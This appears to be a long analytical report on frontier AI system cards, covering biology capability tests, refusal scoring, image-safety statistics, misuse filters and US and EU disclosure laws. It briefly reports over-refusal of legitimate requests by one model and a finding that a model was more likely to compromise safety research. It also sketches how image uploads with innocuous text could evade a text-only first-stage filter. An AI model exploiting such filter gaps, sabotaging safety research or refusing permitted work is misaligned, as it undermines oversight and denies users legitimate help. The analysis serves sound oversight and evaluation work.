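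This makes guessing unlikely to succeed. Four statements have 16 possible combinations, so a random guess has about a 6% chance of being right. With ten statements the chance is about 0.1%. Experts also find the questions hard. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%.

In the GPT-5.2 card of December 2025, OpenAI called 22.1% the median expert score and reported that all its models exceeded it. In its August and September 2026 cards, OpenAI calls the same figure the mean, which is probably right, since these cards cite SecureBio's paper and give more detail. OpenAI now also uses a stricter comparison, based on the expert at the 78th percentile, who scored 30.8%. It treats 31% as the level of a top-fifth expert and as a sign that a model may have reached High.

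The question set has changed too. The GPT-5.2 card describes 350 "fully held-out" questions, meaning OpenAI kept them out of the model's training. In August, OpenAI again used 350 questions and reported that the new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna both scored above 31%. By September the set had 322 questions. OpenAI doesn't explain the reduction where it describes the test, and neither of the later descriptions repeats the phrase "held-out". The omission doesn't mean the questions leaked, but a leak would inflate the scores.

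OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model has reached the High level in biology, and describes only one of them as including images. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% on that test in September, two and a half times the experts' average.

| Test | OpenAI's warning level | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some questions with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
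| Errors added to published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors added to unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed the warning level on three of the four tests once OpenAI counted refusals as correct, and OpenAI treats the model as High. The virology test, which includes images, wasn't decisive because Astra also passed the warning level on two others. But OpenAI is considering retiring those two because models may have become too good at them. The virology test would then be the only one left that puts Astra above the warning level, so its quality would matter much more.

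SecureBio also ran its own tests on a pre-release version of Astra. The model scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 57.7% on a second version of the test, the highest scores SecureBio had seen on either. The month before, xAI had reported a higher score of 67.4% for Grok 4.6 on the original test. SecureBio may not have tested Grok 4.6, or xAI may have scored the answers differently.

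Anthropic has used such questions since at least May 2025, when the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 listed "Multimodal virology" among its biological tests. Anthropic still used the Virology Capabilities Test for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. All three companies have tested whether their models can help with laboratory problems that involve pictures, even though neither of OpenAI's frameworks and none of Anthropic's thresholds requires them to use pictures. This is the best evidence for the more generous reading of the frameworks.

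The scores are weaker evidence of how well the models use images. OpenAI gives one score for the whole set and doesn't state how many questions include an image. If half of them did, a model could answer 75% of the text-only questions correctly and 37% of the others, and still score 56%. Some questions with images may also be answerable from the text alone. OpenAI could check this by rerunning the test without the images, as it did with scientific charts for GPT-5.2.

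### Why a high score doesn't measure refusal

A dangerous-capability test measures the information a model could provide. A model that answers every question in the virology test correctly but refuses to help anyone who seems to be growing a dangerous virus could easily be a safer product than one that scores much lower but never refuses.

Companies keep refusals from lowering these scores. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions for safety reasons, because an attacker may later find a way around refusals. When OpenAI tests a model that does refuse, it also reports the score with every refusal counted as correct. SecureBio ran its ability tests with OpenAI's filters off and left refused questions out of its calculation.

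Astra's virology score depends on how one treats the model's refusals. It is 56% if they count as wrong and 63% if they count as correct. The difference is 7.33 percentage points, so the model must have refused about 7% of the questions. Leaving those questions out would give a score of about 60%.

Using that 7% refusal rate as a safety result for images would be a mistake, because many of the questions are ones a legitimate virologist might ask, and refusing isn't necessarily the right response. Astra refused about 27% of the time on the multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, but those questions were designed around the stages of creating a biological threat, so the difference may have nothing to do with pictures.

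OpenAI measures biological refusals separately. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests and 97.0% of "dual use" ones, which could serve either research or harm. It wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took the requests from red teaming, real use and artificial examples, but doesn't specify whether any included an image. Its general image test no longer has a category for illicit requests, so that test doesn't show how Astra handles biological requests that include images.

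SecureBio also tested refusals, this time with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. OpenAI's summary of this test doesn't mention images either.

The Claude Opus 4 card has a similar imbalance. Its tests of biological ability include one with images, but the sample requests that Anthropic prints from its main test of harmful requests are all typed sentences. That test used tens of thousands of prompts in several languages. When Anthropic repeated the biology prompts with its stronger safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful response. If those prompts were all typed, the result doesn't show whether the safeguards would work when someone uploads a photograph of their experiment and asks what to change.

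### What the misuse filters examine

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on filters to block dangerous help when a model fails to refuse. Neither OpenAI's description of its GPT-6 Astra filters nor Anthropic's published plan for its filters specifies whether they examine images or speech.

OpenAI's system for Astra "scans messages in the conversation" in two stages. First, fast classifiers check whether the content concerns biology or cybersecurity. If any of them flags it, a second model reasons about the response, compares it with a list of threats, and blocks it if the risk is too high.

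The second stage could work well without seeing uploaded images, because it judges the text of the response, and detailed instructions for making a weapon look dangerous whatever prompted them. Short answers that depend on the image are harder to catch. For example, a user might upload photographs of two laboratory dishes and ask, "Which of these went better?" The model replies, "The one on the left. Do the same again." Neither the question nor the reply mentions biology, so a first-stage classifier that reads only text could let the exchange through, and the second stage would never examine it.

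Some of OpenAI's first-stage classifiers may avoid this problem because they look for patterns in the model's internal calculations as it forms a reply, rather than reading the words. To answer the question about the dishes, the model has to process what the photographs show, so its calculations may reveal the subject even when the text doesn't. However, OpenAI doesn't describe the mix of examples it uses to train these classifiers. If nearly all the examples were typed, the classifiers might not recognise the patterns that a photograph produces.

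A simpler version of the same test applies to a cybersecurity filter. Someone could photograph a screen of code instead of pasting the code into the chat. The content would be identical, so any difference in how often the filter caught it would come from the form of the input.

OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards extensively. One part of its automated search for attacks used computing power equivalent to about 200,000 hours on a single A100, a powerful AI chip. Four outside companies also looked for ways around the safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. These are strong results, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the attacks used images. The public account summarizes an internal report and omits details attackers might use, so OpenAI may have tested images without publishing the results. It could have a good reason not to publish which images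 got through, but stating that its filters examine images would reveal little to attackers.

Anthropic's policy commits it to keeping "classifier guards" for biological and chemical weapons at least as robust as its first ones. In its October 2024 plan for such safeguards, Anthropic described classifiers that would analyse "user inputs and AI-generated outputs" as they appeared. That phrase is broad enough to include images, but the plan doesn't mention them.

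The plan also describes slower monitoring behind those classifiers. For example, Anthropic suggests Claude 3 Haiku could scan content cheaply and pass anything suspicious to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models accept images, so this monitoring could have examined uploaded pictures if Anthropic had sent them with the text. The plan is more than two years old and wasn't binding, and Anthropic has since replaced both models with much better ones.

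Speech should be easier to cover. A company could transcribe it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, and run the transcripts through its biology and cybersecurity filters with little extra work, as long as the transcription got the technical terms right. A good test would be a person reading out the name of a virus over a noisy phone line. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept audio, so this doesn't apply to its card, but it does apply to any developer whose most capable model accepts audio.

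## Can scores from different cards be compared?

Scores from different system cards usually can't be compared directly. Developers use different measures, and a single developer may change its requests, grader or settings between cards. In its August 2026 card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones. Comparing models within one table is safer, but readers still need to know how many requests each score covers. OpenAI and Google don't give that number for their image tests.

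### Four measures

| Measure | Formula | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| not_unsafe rate (OpenAI) | Responses that the policies don't disallow ÷ all graded responses | Higher |
| Harmless response rate (Anthropic) | Responses that don't facilitate the harm ÷ all responses to harmful requests | Higher |
| Change from an earlier model (Google) | New model's violation rate − earlier model's violation rate | Lower |
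| Attack success rate within *k* attempts (Gray Swan) | Average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* across scenarios, where *p* is the chance that one attempt works | Lower |

The last formula assumes that attempts in a scenario are independent and equally likely to work.

The first three measures can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose a model gives 200 responses to harmful requests with images, and 184 of them are fine. Ten break the developer's policy without helping anyone cause harm, for example by describing a photographed wound in gory detail. The other six give real help with causing harm, such as advice on altering a photographed cheque.

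The model's not_unsafe rate is 184/200, or 0.92, because 16 responses break the policy. Its harmless response rate is 194/200, or 97%, because six responses facilitate harm. The third score also depends on the earlier model. If that model broke the policy in 24 of 200 responses, the violation rate fell from 12% to 8% and the score is −4. If it broke the policy in ten, the rate rose from 5% to 8% and the score is +3, even though the new model's responses are the same.

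In practice, the first two measures may be closer than this. The gap depends on how many responses fall into the middle group, which each company defines by its own rules.

If the six harmful responses came from 200 attempted attacks, and every attempt had the same 3% chance of working, the behaviour reported as 97% could also be reported as a 37% attack success rate within 15 attempts.

None of the four measures counts refusals of harmless requests. On its evaluations hub, a web page of safety results, OpenAI therefore pairs not_unsafe with not_overrefuse, which checks that the model complied with a benign request. Readers need both scores because a model can do well on not_unsafe by refusing harmless requests too. GPT-6 Luna, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2026, resisted jailbreaks much better than earlier models, but OpenAI cautions that some of the model's higher scores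 may reflect a broader tendency to refuse even legitimate requests.

### What has to match

Two scores are comparable only if the developer gave both models the same requests, and even a small change is worth disclosing. When Anthropic reported Claude Mythos 5.1's scores on a test of diagnosing engineering problems, it used slightly more problems than it had the month before. It called the two sets of scores "not directly comparable", although it thought the extra problems made little difference.

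The categories have to match too. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three changes from earlier cards. Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split self-harm and disordered eating into separate tests, and merged two child safety tests. Such changes can shift an overall score even if the model behaves as before. If a model scored 99% in each of nine equally weighted categories, adding a tenth in which it scored 90% would lower its overall score from 99% to 98.1%.

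Developers may also count different things under the same name. In most of its text tests, OpenAI grades only the model's final response. In its simulated conversations about mental health, it grades every message from the model and reports the share that are safe. A model that gave one unsafe reply out of ten would score 0.9 for that conversation, however dangerous that reply was.

A change of grader can have a large effect on scores. GPT-5.1 Thinking's score on self-harm tests with images rose by about five points between two of OpenAI's cards, probably because the grader improved.

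Scores also depend on which safeguards are on during testing. OpenAI tests its image generator with all its filters on, but runs its main text tests of chat models without them. A similar mismatch affects the prompt injection results for agents that operate computers.

Reasoning effort is easy to overlook because it can differ within one card. In August, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest effort available in ChatGPT, to reflect most use, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the models could do. Both choices make sense, but they mean that the card's virology score and image safety scores describe the same model at very different effort levels. A user who turns up the effort gets a combination of ability and safety that the card's tests didn't measure.

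Finally, the model version has to match. The August image table lists three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, and the same name in two tables may refer to different versions.

### Example 1: 370 and 375 out of 378

In 2024, Anthropic published the counts behind its image safety scores, so readers can work out how much chance could have affected the scores. Claude 3 Opus responded harmlessly in 370 of 378 cases and Claude 3 Sonnet in 375. Another 378 similar cases would probably have given slightly different totals. A 95% interval accounts for this variation by giving a range of underlying rates that fit the observed count. If Anthropic repeated the test many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

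The simplest textbook formula works badly for scores near 100%, and would put Sonnet's upper limit at an impossible 100.1%. The Wilson interval avoids this. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96, the interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives intervals of 95.9% to 98.9% for Opus and 97.7% to 99.7% for Sonnet. They overlap between 97.7% and 98.9%, so both models could easily have the same underlying rate, such as 98.5%.

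Two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little, so it helps to check the difference directly. Opus failed eight times and Sonnet three. If each of these 11 failures was equally likely to come from either model, the split would be at least this uneven about 23% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that Sonnet was safer.

These calculations account only for chance and treat the cases as independent. If Anthropic's testers used the same image in several conversations, the true uncertainty would be larger. The intervals also don't account for mistakes in judging the responses, or for the testers possibly missing the kinds of images that would have caused the most failures.

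### Example 2: a gap of 3.2 points

OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its image test, but its statements about statistical significance give some indication of it. In the August card, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.982 on extremism and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.950, which correspond to failure rates of 1.8% and 5.0%. OpenAI reported no statistically significant difference between them.

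Assume that both models answered the same number of requests, that the responses were independent, and that OpenAI used an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level. Under such a test, a difference is significant if two equally safe models would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If *d* is the difference between the failure rates (0.032) and *m* is their average (0.034), this happens when the number of requests per model is greater than:

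1.96² × 2*m*(1 − *m*) ÷ *d*²

The result is 246, so if the assumptions hold, OpenAI used fewer than about 250 extremism requests per model. The table shows how the interpretation of the same two scores would change with the number of requests.

| Requests per model | Chance of a gap this large if the models were equally safe | 95% interval for Sol's extra failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | −1.8 to 8.2 points |
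| 250 | 4.8% | 0.0 to 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 1.6 to 4.8 points |

If the test used 100 requests, Sol might be anywhere from slightly safer than the older model to much less safe, and "no significant difference" would mainly mean that the test was too small to tell. If it used 1,000, Sol would almost certainly be less safe, and OpenAI's description of the models as "on par" would be wrong. If OpenAI published the number of requests, readers would know which case applies.

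The limit of 250 depends on the assumptions. It would be about 175 at the 10% level, which OpenAI used for a different comparison in July. It could also be lower than 250 if OpenAI compared the models request by request, since they may fail on many of the same requests.

The decimals can also suggest how many requests a test contains. With 53 requests, a model can score 48/53 (0.906) or 49/53 (0.925), but nothing in between. All 13 text scores for extremism in the July and August cards fit a set of 53. On that test, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.943 and Sol scored 0.906, a difference of only two responses.

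By the same method, no set smaller than 555 could produce all six extremism scores in the August image table. With 555 independent responses per model, the gap between 0.982 and 0.950 would be clearly significant, with about a 0.3% probability of arising by chance.

OpenAI may have collected several responses to each request, which would reconcile the two results. About 140 requests with four responses each would give enough responses to explain the decimals. But responses to the same request tend to be alike, so they would provide much less information than responses to 555 separate requests.

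Alternatively, OpenAI may have compared Sol with the original GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 0.969, as the image section doesn't specify which version it used. That smaller gap would be significant only with more than about 830 independent responses. But a comparison with the original version doesn't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 0.930. With 555 independent responses, Luna's decline from either version would be highly significant, yet OpenAI says it has "low statistical significance". It therefore seems more likely that the test used several responses per request.

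OpenAI does give 95% intervals for a set of text jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card. On severe biological requests, for instance, Astra refused 98.2% of the attacks, with an interval of 96.8% to 99.5%. The widths of the intervals suggest roughly 400 prompts per category. OpenAI could provide the same information about its image test by adding an interval to each score.

### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Image scores of 0.998 and 0.999 may differ by a single response, and two perfect scores don't show that two models are equally safe. If a model passes all 100 requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. If it passes all 1,000 requests in a larger test, that upper limit falls to about 0.3%.

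Grading errors can set a ceiling below 100%. If a grader wrongly fails one safe response in 100, a perfectly safe model will score about 99%. OpenAI thinks leading models' scores are approaching such a "noise ceiling" on HealthBench, its public test of health advice. Near the ceiling, a new model may score higher only because its wording suits the grader better.

Public tests become saturated too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page marks that test, which Anthropic used to measure over-refusal in Claude 3, as saturated. The test has 450 prompts, some harmless and some unsafe. But the response to every prompt is public, so researchers can count the prompts that two models handled differently and read the replies, which they can't do when a card reports only a score, such as 0.999.

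### Past failures and ordinary use

OpenAI avoids saturation in its main text tests by building them from cases that earlier models handled badly. This can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 100 of 10,000 ordinary requests, so both score 99%, and 20 of those failures are shared. If a developer builds a test from the older model's 100 failures and both models respond as they did before, the older one scores zero and the newer one scores 80%.

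OpenAI's jailbreak tests show an extreme version of this effect. OpenAI used attacking models to generate prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the prompts about high-risk biology, while Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI says low scores for the older models are expected because of how it made the prompts. Astra's improvement is probably real, since half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in training, but the size of the gap is weak evidence about everyday use.

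OpenAI's forecasts from past ChatGPT conversations are a better guide to everyday use, though they cover only text. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company forecast that 0.07% of the model's replies would break the rules on sexual content, a statistically significant increase from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. On the test built from difficult cases, Sol failed 5.2% of the time in the sexual content category, about 74 times the forecast rate, and did very slightly better than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

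Developers use the difficult cases to test whether a model can handle requests that have caused trouble before, and the forecasts to estimate how often trouble will occur. They need both because a rare failure can matter a great deal if it involves, say, a suicidal teenager.

Results from tests and real use can also conflict. In August, Sol scored 0.901 in simulated conversations about self-harm, significantly worse than the 0.967 scored by the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses on that subject when it tried Sol with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may have been unrealistically persistent, or the failures may have been too rare for the trial to detect.

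### Why developers keep changing the tests

Developers have good reasons to change their tests. When OpenAI opened its evaluations hub in May 2025, it argued that older methods become outdated as models become more capable, according to eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is ‘Making AI Models More Secure’* (2025). Continuing to run a test that models already pass almost every time wastes effort and produces reassuring scores that provide little information.

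Threats also change. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its test conversations about tracking and surveillance to keep up with new methods of abuse. Developers also need to fix faulty graders and revise their tests when their policies change. If a test stays the same for years, a developer may gradually start training for it without intending to.

Trends across cards are hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.975 on extremism with images in July and 0.950 in August. No model version appears in both tables, so readers can't tell whether the newer version of Sol was less safe or the test had become harder.

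A developer that replaces a test can keep scores comparable over time by running the same few models on both versions and publishing both sets of scores. If every model scores three points lower on the new version, the new version is probably harder. OpenAI does part of this when it reruns older models, but later updates to those models weaken the comparison. A model with open weights would be a more stable reference point.

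Anthropic already tracks its models' abilities against a fixed reference point. Its capability index combines results from many benchmarks and sets the score of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from June 2024, at 130. As Anthropic adds new models and results, it recalculates all the other scores. In September 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98, with a 95% interval of 158.20 to 169.00. A similar index for image safety would need at least one unchanged model that the developer retests for every card.

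## What do laws and reporting standards require?

Three American states have passed laws that require public reports on the most powerful AI models. None of these laws requires the developer to state in the report whether the model accepts images, speech or video. The European Union collects this information, but it goes to regulators and business customers rather than the public.

### California

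California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text of the law, State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), the developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases such a model. The report must include:

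- the developer's website and a way to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the "modalities of output" it supports
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their own safety frameworks. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

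The list covers a model's outputs but not its inputs. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, for example, accepts text, images, video and sound but replies only in text. If the law applied to that model, Google could comply by listing only "text". The intended uses might reveal more about inputs, since a developer that recommends a model for reading X-rays expects people to upload them.

A developer could also add image input to an existing model without publishing a new report. The law requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies.

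Like the companies' own frameworks, the required risk summaries leave out most harms that people can cause with photographs. The summaries only have to cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Grok's altered photographs do not meet that definition, so xAI's Grok 4.20 card, published three months after the law took effect, did not have to cover them.

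For catastrophic risks, a card that reported only text tests would probably comply too, because the law lets developers choose the tests in their own frameworks. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". But the law also requires large developers to follow their frameworks. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against "all plausible known vectors", so a regulator could argue that OpenAI would break the law if it protected only against typed requests.

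Developers may redact required information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules don't cover information that the law never required, so a developer can omit its image results without mentioning that they exist.

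The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. Reporting the results of tests that used typed prompts is not misleading if the company says the prompts were typed. The company would be more likely to violate the law if it wrote that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon when it knew that photographs got past the model's refusals.

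Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B is almost certainly too small for SB 53 to cover, but Microsoft published separate failure rates for typed requests and requests with images. That is more than the law requires of OpenAI or Google.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) lists the same required report contents as California's law. The list includes output modalities but not input modalities, so a card with only text tests would satisfy it in New York too.

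New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" in their frameworks how they handle catastrophic risks, while California requires only that they describe their approach. The New York act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" to promote safety and transparency. The office could therefore try to require a list of inputs, or separate results for text and images, without new legislation.

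The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's limit is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Illinois has enacted a similar law, *Public Act 104-0538*. Its list of what developers must report also names only output modalities, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

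More states may pass similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and finds an emerging consensus that developers should publish and follow safety frameworks. That consensus will have little effect on image testing if the frameworks don't mention images.

### Federal proposals

Congress could replace these state laws. President Trump signed an order against state AI regulation on 11 December 2025, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). An executive order can direct federal agencies to oppose state laws but can't repeal them. New York finalized its act three months after the order.

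Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. If Congress passed such a bill without reporting rules, developers might have to disclose less than they do now.

In the House, the FRONTIER Act would require model cards, independent audits and incident reports nationwide. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026 and want uniform standards to replace differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that one sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, but not yet the full text. Lawmakers could therefore still add input modalities to the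 bill's requirements.

If California designates an equivalent federal rule for reporting serious incidents, developers can follow that rule instead of the state's. This option doesn't cover transparency reports, so the state's requirements for those reports remain until Congress or a court removes them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has required documentation from developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all these developers. A third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few that make the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page.

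The transparency chapter comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, where the developer ticks boxes for text, image, audio and video inputs and gives the maximum size of each. The American laws have no equivalent item. This item covers only which inputs the model accepts, so a developer that had tested only typed requests could still correctly tick all four boxes.

The form is also not public. Its columns show which answers go to the EU's AI Office, to national authorities and to "downstream providers", the businesses that build a model into their own products. A company making a homework app would learn that a model accepts photographs, but not how safely it responds to them. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* lists what developers must give each audience, and for the public it lists only a summary of the model's training material.

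Under the safety chapter, the developer sends the AI Office a separate report explaining how it assessed and reduced a model's severe risks. The code calls for a public summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce those risks, and the developer can remove sensitive details from it. The AI Office may therefore have seen image results that no card contains. Judging by its title, Google's long *Safety & Security Report* on Gemini 4 Argon may be a public version of one of these reports.

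It is harder to predict whether a text-only safety report would satisfy the AI Office than whether it would satisfy California's list. Officials can ask follow-up questions, and a developer that has ticked "images" on one form would have trouble explaining why its safety report doesn't cover them.

### Voluntary standards

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition. Stanford University (2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though the researchers had also changed the criteria and made several stricter. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

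The index has no pass mark and combines many subjects into one score. A company could lose every point related to image safety and still score well if it disclosed a lot about its training data and business practices. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a company reports image tests.

The 2025 scores also predate the newest cards. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models the scores are based on, which include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 3. OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted their own reports for scoring, while the researchers prepared the reports on Anthropic and xAI.

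STREAM is narrower and more relevant to individual tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed it as a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. Developers can use it as a checklist when writing a card, and readers can use it to judge whether the card has enough detail to show how rigorous a test was.

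A card that reports only text tests could probably still do well on STREAM, because the standard is about how clearly a card describes its tests. A clear description would at least show that a test used only text. For mixed tests, such as OpenAI's virology questions, it could also state how many questions include an image. STREAM does not currently cover hate speech, self-harm or photographs of strangers.

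Canadian government advice would be harder to satisfy with text-only tests. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state which contexts of use a test is meant to inform, and document their metrics, datasets and procedures. A developer following this advice would have to state that a text-only test informs only text use. If its product also accepted images, audio or video, readers would see that the test did not cover those inputs.

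### How much should developers publish?

The main argument for fuller disclosure is that outsiders can find mistakes developers miss. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares recent cards with STREAM, argues that more detailed reports would let a wider range of experts suggest better methods. For example, if OpenAI had disclosed a few of the failed responses from its self-harm test with images, an outside expert might have noticed the faulty grader sooner.

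There is also a case for compulsory disclosure. Stanford University concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, because the industry as a whole has no strong incentives either way. A company that publishes a poor image safety score can be criticised for it, as Google can for the +3.1 it reported for Gemini 3 Pro, while a competitor that publishes nothing avoids that criticism. Requiring every company to disclose its results would remove this disadvantage. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

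Developers have two serious replies. The first is that publishing details can help attackers. Suppose a system card reported that a model gave dangerous biological help in response to 1% of typed requests and 15% of requests with photographs. Anyone planning an attack would then know to include photographs. A company could reasonably withhold such a result.

The second reply is that publishing a test's prompts can spoil the test. The prompts can end up in training data, deliberately or by accident, and a later model may do well because it was trained on them. Microsoft has already trained one model on VLGuard. Replacing a spoiled set can be expensive, especially when virologists have to write the questions.

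Both replies justify withholding prompts and successful attacks, but not the number of requests in a test, which would be of no practical use to an attacker and would not help a model cheat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws similar lines in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. It places high-level findings, results on public benchmarks and a study's limitations in a public tier. It reserves in-depth methods for trusted networks, and specific vulnerabilities and private datasets for private disclosure. If a test left out images, that is surely one of its limitations, so developers could make it public under the industry's own scheme.

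The table applies the same approach to image tests. The suggested audiences are one reasonable division, but a particularly alarming result might call for more caution.

| Detail | What readers could learn | Risk of publishing it | Suggested audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests in each category | How much chance could affect the score | Almost none | Public |
| Share of requests that include an image | Whether a combined score reflects images | Almost none | Public |
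| Whether filters were on, and whether they examine images | Whether the score describes the model or the product | Small | Public |
| A few sample prompts, then removed from the test | Whether the harm depends on the picture | Loss of those prompts | Public |
| Failure rates by type of harm and input | Where the model is weak | Could direct attackers to a weakness | Regulators first, then the public after a fix |
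| The full set of prompts and responses | Whether the grader was right | Spoils the test | Reviewers who agree to keep it private |
| Attacks that worked | How the safeguards failed | Gives attackers a method | The developer and those helping to fix the problem |

A system card could cover the first three rows in one sentence, such as "We used 400 harmful requests, 250 of which included an image, with product filters off." Anthropic's Claude 3 card covered the fourth row and much of the first three in 2024.

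A developer with a good reason to withhold an image test result could still state that it ran the test. California already requires this kind of notice when a company redacts required information. If the state added image tests to the information it requires, readers could tell a withheld result from a test that the developer never ran.

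## What can outside reviewers check?

Outside reviewers can check some claims in a system card by reading it. To check others, they need access to the model, special permission from the developer, or the developer's private records.

| Who can check | Example of a claim | What checking it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with the document | Google's summary that Gemini 3 Pro is safer than its predecessor | Comparing the summary with the image row of the table below it, where the model did worse |
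| Anyone who can use the model | OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.2 Thinking often answers questions about missing charts | Removing the charts from CharXiv, a public benchmark, and asking the questions |
| Evaluators with special access | GPT-6 Astra's score on virology questions, some with images, with the filters off | Running the questions on a version that the public can't use |
| Nobody outside the company | Google's statement that most replies flagged by its tests were false positives or mild violations | Reading the flagged replies, which Google hasn't published |

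### Reading the document

Outside reviewers can compare system cards without running a model. Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, did this in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. They also said that Anthropic reported several safety declines "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". For example, the UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. Anthropic included that result in the card, but the reviewers objected to how little emphasis it received.

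Readers can also look for inconsistencies. In the main text of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 78.05% of a set of debugging problems from its own research, which is below its warning level for "High" ability in AI self-improvement. In an appendix on two smaller models, it describes Astra as below the "Critical" level on the same test. Both statements can be true because Critical is the higher level, but someone who read only the appendix might think Astra had already reached High.

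Omissions are harder to confirm. The table of contents in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 has no entry for image safety, but a reviewer would have to read all 200-odd pages to be sure that the card contains no image safety results.

### How developers record corrections

The GPT-6 Astra card begins with a change log, which has six entries from September 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 September | Clarified what the alignment tests can show, and expanded on their limits |
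| 9 September | Revised and renamed a section on whether the model reasons about how it will be graded, removed a chart and added examples |
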